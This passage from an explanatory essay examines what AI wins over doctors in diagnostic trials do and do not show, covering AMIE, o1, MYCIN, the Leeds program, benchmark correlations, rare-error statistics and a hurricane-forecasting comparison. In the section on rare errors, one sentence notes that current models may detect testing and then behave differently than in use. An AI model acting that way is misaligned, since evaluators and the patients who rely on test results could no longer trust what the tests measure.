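Google's AMIE interviews the patient, which might prevent the loss of facts that Bean and colleagues found. It asks about gaps in the history and summarizes its understanding for the patient to correct before suggesting diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Google and hospital staff ran the study together. The patients typed their answers up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched over a video link, ready to step in.

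The supervising physician never had to stop a conversation, but clarified or corrected something on three occasions. Of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, 90% had their final diagnosis, or something very close, on the model's list of up to seven. It was among the first three for 75% and came first for 56%. This suggests that patients can supply enough facts when a model asks for them. But the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who had mental health complaints, were pregnant or had only a phone to type on.

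Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' about equally. They also found no significant difference in how appropriate and safe the treatment plans were, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient. Most of those who answered a survey had also read AMIE's conversation before the visit, so some of their diagnoses may have come from AMIE.

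The same overlap could have inflated AMIE's 90%. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of a clinician who had seen AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. Some of the 52 probably had minor illnesses that were easy to recognize, but some clinicians may also have accepted AMIE's suggestions without checking them.

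The Boston study could not measure whether AMIE improved anyone's care, because every patient used it. Google has since run a randomized study through its health app, from November 2025 to May 2026. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that it compared a minimally instructed chatbot with language models designed to prepare patients for an appointment. That design can show which kind of chatbot prepares patients better, but not whether patients would do just as well without one.

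## What a win over experts supports

When a program outscores doctors in a trial, the result is direct evidence about one set of cases under one set of rules. We need further evidence to conclude that the program would do well in another hospital or that patients would be safe with it. Researchers later collected much of that evidence for the older programs, but they have not yet done so for the newest ones.

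| Program | Cases and how chosen | Input | Comparator | Reference standard | Result | Later use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 emergency admissions to one unit | Registrars' findings | Most senior clinician to see each patient | Mostly operations | 91.8% vs. 79.6% | 48–68% right elsewhere; junior doctors improved |
| MYCIN, 1979 | 10 difficult meningitis cases from old charts | Written summaries | 9 prescribers, including 5 specialists | Blinded specialists' opinions | 65% vs. 62.5% for the best specialist | Never reached the wards |
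| INTERNIST-1, 1982 | 19 teaching cases, after 23 exclusions | Findings its developers entered | Hospital clinicians; case discussants | Published final diagnoses | 58% vs. 65% and 81% | Successor got 36–40% on ward patients |
| Goldman's protocol, 1988 | 4,770 emergency patients with chest pain | Doctors' findings | Treating physicians | Whether the patient had a heart attack | Specificity 74% vs. 71%; similar sensitivity | Trial of similar advice found no change in admissions |
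| o1, 2026 | 76 admitted emergency patients, chosen at random | Records at triage | 2 internists | Physicians' review of full records | 67% vs. 55% and 50% | Not yet known |
| MAI-DxO, 2026 | Complex published cases | Simulated patient file | Generalists with references | Published final diagnoses | 83% vs. 36% | Not yet known |

The results did not predict well how the programs fared later. MYCIN was never used to treat a patient despite winning, and the successor to INTERNIST-1, which lost, stayed on sale for years. The Leeds program had the largest lead of the four older programs but lost it in its own hospital's emergency department. The Boston heart instrument changed doctors' decisions in two large trials, but it isn't in the table because those trials did not compare it with doctors.

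### From a score to a claim

Scores have mostly held up on new cases of the same kind. The Leeds program stayed above 91% as its trial added patients, and Microsoft's system did about as well on its 56 newest cases as on the full set. MYCIN's developers had stopped work on its medical knowledge before they published their result, so its 65% score is based on ten patients.

Moving a program to another place could reduce its performance much more. In the three Scottish hospitals that Sutton studied, clinicians beat the Leeds program every time. But Goldman's protocol still compared well with physicians across six hospitals, and the Boston instrument kept most of its accuracy in Pittsburgh. Both used only a few findings, some of them from an ECG, whereas the Leeds program depended on doctors everywhere agreeing on what counts as guarding. The o1 experiment drew its patients from one hospital,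 so it can't show whether language models perform as well elsewhere.

The old programs usually failed when researchers extended them to other tasks, as the Leeds method did with dyspepsia. Language models do much better on other tasks, which is the main reason to interpret their wins differently.

People who used a program generally gained only part of its advantage, though doctors using GPT-4 gained most of it on questions about patient management. Members of the public who used chatbots were worse at naming medical conditions than those who didn't.

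The evidence on patients' outcomes is thinner. Neither the randomized trial of abdominal pain tools nor Penda's randomized trial of a language model showed clearly that patients did better. The same gap exists for simpler tools. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 randomized trials of diagnostic prediction rules, which are short formulas or checklists for a single condition. Most of the trials had a management decision as the main outcome, and most were at high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three of six areas.

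The o1 researchers don't dispute that this evidence is missing. MedicalBrief quotes their abstract, which concludes that language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and that prospective trials are therefore urgently needed.

One of these claims can be true of a program even if the one before it is false. In the eight English hospitals, the Leeds program was much less accurate than in 1971 but still helped the junior doctors. A hospital that rejected the program for losing accuracy would have lost that help.

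A program's large lead over doctors can also shrink to a small benefit for patients, even if no step between advice and outcome fails completely. Suppose that for 15 of every 100 patients, the program is right and the doctor is wrong. If doctors consult it for half of these patients, accept its advice half of the time, and the better diagnosis improves the outcome half of the time, then about 2 patients in 100 benefit (15 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Any harm from wrong advice would reduce that number. The calculation also leaves out what doctors can learn from a program and apply to later patients, as they seem to have done with the Leeds teaching package.

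### Does one win imply others?

A surgeon who is unusually good at diagnosing appendicitis is probably also good at diagnosing gallstones, because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others and surgeons have broadly similar training. We can't make that inference about the Leeds program, which contained only frequencies for seven diagnoses.

Language models are more like the surgeon in this respect. In *benchmark correlations*, the research group Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). For benchmarks from different categories, the median was 0.68.

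Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above the average model on a medical benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 makes the best guess for its score on a benchmark from another category 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 standard deviations above average, with a standard error of √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73. The model would then have about a 97% chance of beating the average model there too, compared with 50% if the scores were uncorrelated.

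But these correlations compare models with other models, not with people. If experts in the second field stood three standard deviations above the average model, the same calculation would give our model about a 1% chance of matching them. Such a gap is plausible. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single difficulty scale doesn't work for both. A model that outscores physicians at diagnosis will probably outscore weaker models at most tasks, but it may still lose to an ordinary person at some of them.

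Other researchers have used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on each of twelve benchmarks. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the total variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

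The close agreement counts for less because both analyses took their scores from one leaderboard, run by the company Artificial Analysis. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used the data behind an index of 39 benchmarks, the main component captured only about half of the variation. The share depends on which tests and models are included, but each analysis found a large common component.

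Zhu also tested how well a model's average score on eleven benchmarks predicted its score on a twelfth, which was one of four meant to represent professional work. The average explained 77% of the variation. This supports generalizing from a model's scores, but it also means that someone who knows a model's scores on a dozen benchmarks learns little about its general capability from a thirteenth.

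Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the confidence interval for the drop included zero. So for two models released in the same month, a lead on one benchmark is probably weaker evidence of a lead on another than the raw correlations imply.

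Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why the scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds.

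A hospital may want to use a model that diagnoses well for an unusual task, such as sorting referral letters written in a local shorthand. If the model's skill at diagnosis comes from a general ability, it could probably handle the letters too. If its skills depend on the specific tasks it was trained on, it could handle them only if a developer had trained it on something similar, which the hospital usually can't find out.

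Some evidence supports the contingent view. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component that separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at tasks like operating a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what people took to be Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI considered this only slight evidence and thought developers' heavy spending on specialized training data might be stronger evidence. But developers could be buying that data even if training on it helps with many other tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also found some specialization, although a single capability number predicted most scores well.

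The results within medicine are mixed too. The same o1-preview model outscored physicians by a wide margin on both written reasoning and management plans, without being programmed separately for each. MYCIN could not have attempted a general diagnosis. Yet o1-preview's progress on those tasks did not carry over to estimating probabilities before and after a test, where it did about as well as the older GPT-4.

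A common factor also doesn't establish what the benchmarks measure. If they all reward well-organized written answers, the factor will partly reflect skill at writing them. Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the test is only weakly linked to the ability it is named for. According to Zhu, the review found that 53.4% of benchmarks came with evidence of such a link, and only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

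Zhu's benchmarks do not test examining patients or noticing when they are getting worse, so we cannot use the common factor to predict how well a model would do at either task. Zhu also leaves open whether high scores predict good performance on real professional tasks.

I think a language model's win over experts is real evidence that it will do well on other written tasks, and far better evidence of this than a rule-based system's win was. But it is weak evidence that the model will beat experts at any particular one.

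### Rare and serious errors

In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments on the o1 study, Gustavo Carneiro said that benchmark results can measure the quality of reasoning but not the safety of a system. One reason is that average accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose one program misdiagnoses 10% of patients, but only by confusing two harmless conditions. Another misdiagnoses 5%, but a fifth of its errors send home someone who needs an emergency operation. The second program is more accurate, but it endangers 1 patient in 100.

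Adams and colleagues counted "bad" diagnostic errors separately. These were cases in which a patient needed emergency surgery but the first doctor diagnosed a non-surgical condition or made no diagnosis. The rate fell from 6.3% to 2.7% after the Leeds program was introduced, which is more informative about safety than the rise in overall accuracy.

The rarer an error is, the more cases a trial needs to detect it. If a system fails on a share *p* of patients, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

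upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 304 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism in its ten cases, but its true failure rate could have been as high as 26%. The Leeds trial and Microsoft's preprint each had 304 cases. A system with a perfect record on that many cases could still fail one patient in 100, or one a day at a clinic that sees 100 patients a day. Lowering that limit to one failure every ten days would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

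Only patients who have a disease can be used to measure how often a program misses it, so the relevant sample is also smaller than the whole trial. In the Leeds trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and the program missed one, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5.5%. The o1 study had only 18 cases for its "cannot-miss" diagnoses.

Detecting a difference in deaths required a very large study. Adams and colleagues reported that deaths associated with a serious management error fell from 0.17% of patients (about seven of 4,075) to 0.04% (about five of 12,662; *p* = 0.04). Even with almost 17,000 patients, a few deaths either way would have changed the conclusion.

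All of these bounds assume that the cases are independent and that the test cases resemble those in use. The second assumption fails if the program moves to a hospital with different patients, or if doctors start consulting it about problems it was not built for, as with McCarthy's cholera patient. When a developer replaces the model, the old version's clean record doesn't automatically carry over to the new one. Current models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in use.

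### The case for trusting the formula

Doctors also make rare and serious errors, and in a long line of research, simple formulas did as well as experts or better. A cautious hospital that took these numbers as a reason never to adopt anything would be overlooking that evidence.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. The formulas were often crude. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a scale added up 30 ratings of each patient, using weights that its author had set by judgement. Across all 343 patients, the published percentages work out to about 81% correct predictions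 for the scale and 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists.

Some of the ratings on that scale were vague clinical impressions. The scale's advantage was that it combined them the same way every time. Similarly, at Leeds, registrars examined the patients and the program did the arithmetic.

Grove and colleagues later analyzed 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields, and published the full account in 2000. They treated a difference as meaningful if it was at least about as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference.

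Results in medical diagnosis are less one-sided. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) reviewed 46 comparisons between a prediction rule and doctors' judgement of the same patients. They looked at the share of patients cleared by each method who actually had the disease. The shares were similar in 36 comparisons, and the rule did better in 2 and worse in 8. In 9 of the 36 similar comparisons, however, the rule cleared more patients, which could spare them unnecessary tests.

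Two features of the studies help explain why doctors did better here than in Grove's analysis. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors had collected their findings in a structured way, and the Leeds studies suggest that forms alone make doctors considerably more accurate. Sanders and colleagues also accepted only rules that had been tested on patients other than those used to build them, which removed the advantage a rule has on the patients it was built from. However, many of the studies did not make clear whether the researchers applying the rule knew the final diagnosis, and knowing it would tend to favor the rule.

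Often the two methods simply used different thresholds. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs, a rule cleared 24% of them and doctors cleared 67%. The rule missed about 22 of the 561 clots, and the doctors missed about 163. But following the rule would have sent about 3,500 more patients for further tests, or roughly 25 for each additional clot found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the clots and the tests are, which accuracy figures don't measure.

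If a tool is more accurate than the doctors who would otherwise decide, leaving it unused also leads to deaths. So a hospital should compare a program's failures with what happens to patients without it, rather than with perfection. Before the Leeds program was introduced, 6.3% of patients in the eight-hospital study suffered a bad diagnostic error. If a program made no such errors in 50 comparable patients, that would already be good evidence that it was safer. If a hospital waited for 3,000 error-free cases before adopting the program, its patients would face the old error rate in the meantime.

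This argument is strongest when doctors are often wrong, the program has done well on similar patients, and someone is recording its errors. It's weaker when doctors rarely make the error in question, because the program then has to be extremely reliable to improve on them. The program may also make errors that no doctor would, which could be harder for staff to catch.

### Questions to ask about the next win

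A reader who sees a headline about AI beating experts can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Who chose the cases, and which ones did they leave out?
- Could the system have seen the answers before?
- Who prepared the information it received?
- Did the experts have the tools, time and colleagues they normally would?
- What decided which answers were right?
- How many cases would have to change for the lead to disappear?
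- What were its worst errors, and how many cases could have revealed them?
- Has anyone other than the developers tested it somewhere else?
- What happened when people used it?

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a good example from outside medicine. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared its forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

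On several of these questions, this win is more convincing than any of the medical ones in the table. The test used real storms instead of published puzzles, and the model could not have memorized paths that the storms had not yet taken. Each storm's actual path showed who was right, so the test did not need a panel of experts. Lowry also did not work for the developer.

According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. So forecasters who could consult AI still predicted storm paths less accurately than this model did by itself, much like the doctors who had GPT-4.

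Part of one season contains only a few storms, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction, so hundreds of forecasts may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent cases. The 30% is also the model's largest lead, not its average.

Average error is a poor measure of safety here too, because a miss over open ocean counts the same as one that leaves a city without warning. Even if the model had correctly predicted the landfall of five out of five hurricanes, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%. A better forecast also saves lives only if officials evacuate the right towns and people leave.

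The center has good reason to give the model a lot of weight when forecasting a storm's path. But DeepMind built the model to predict weather, so its win is no more evidence of general capability than the Leeds program's was.
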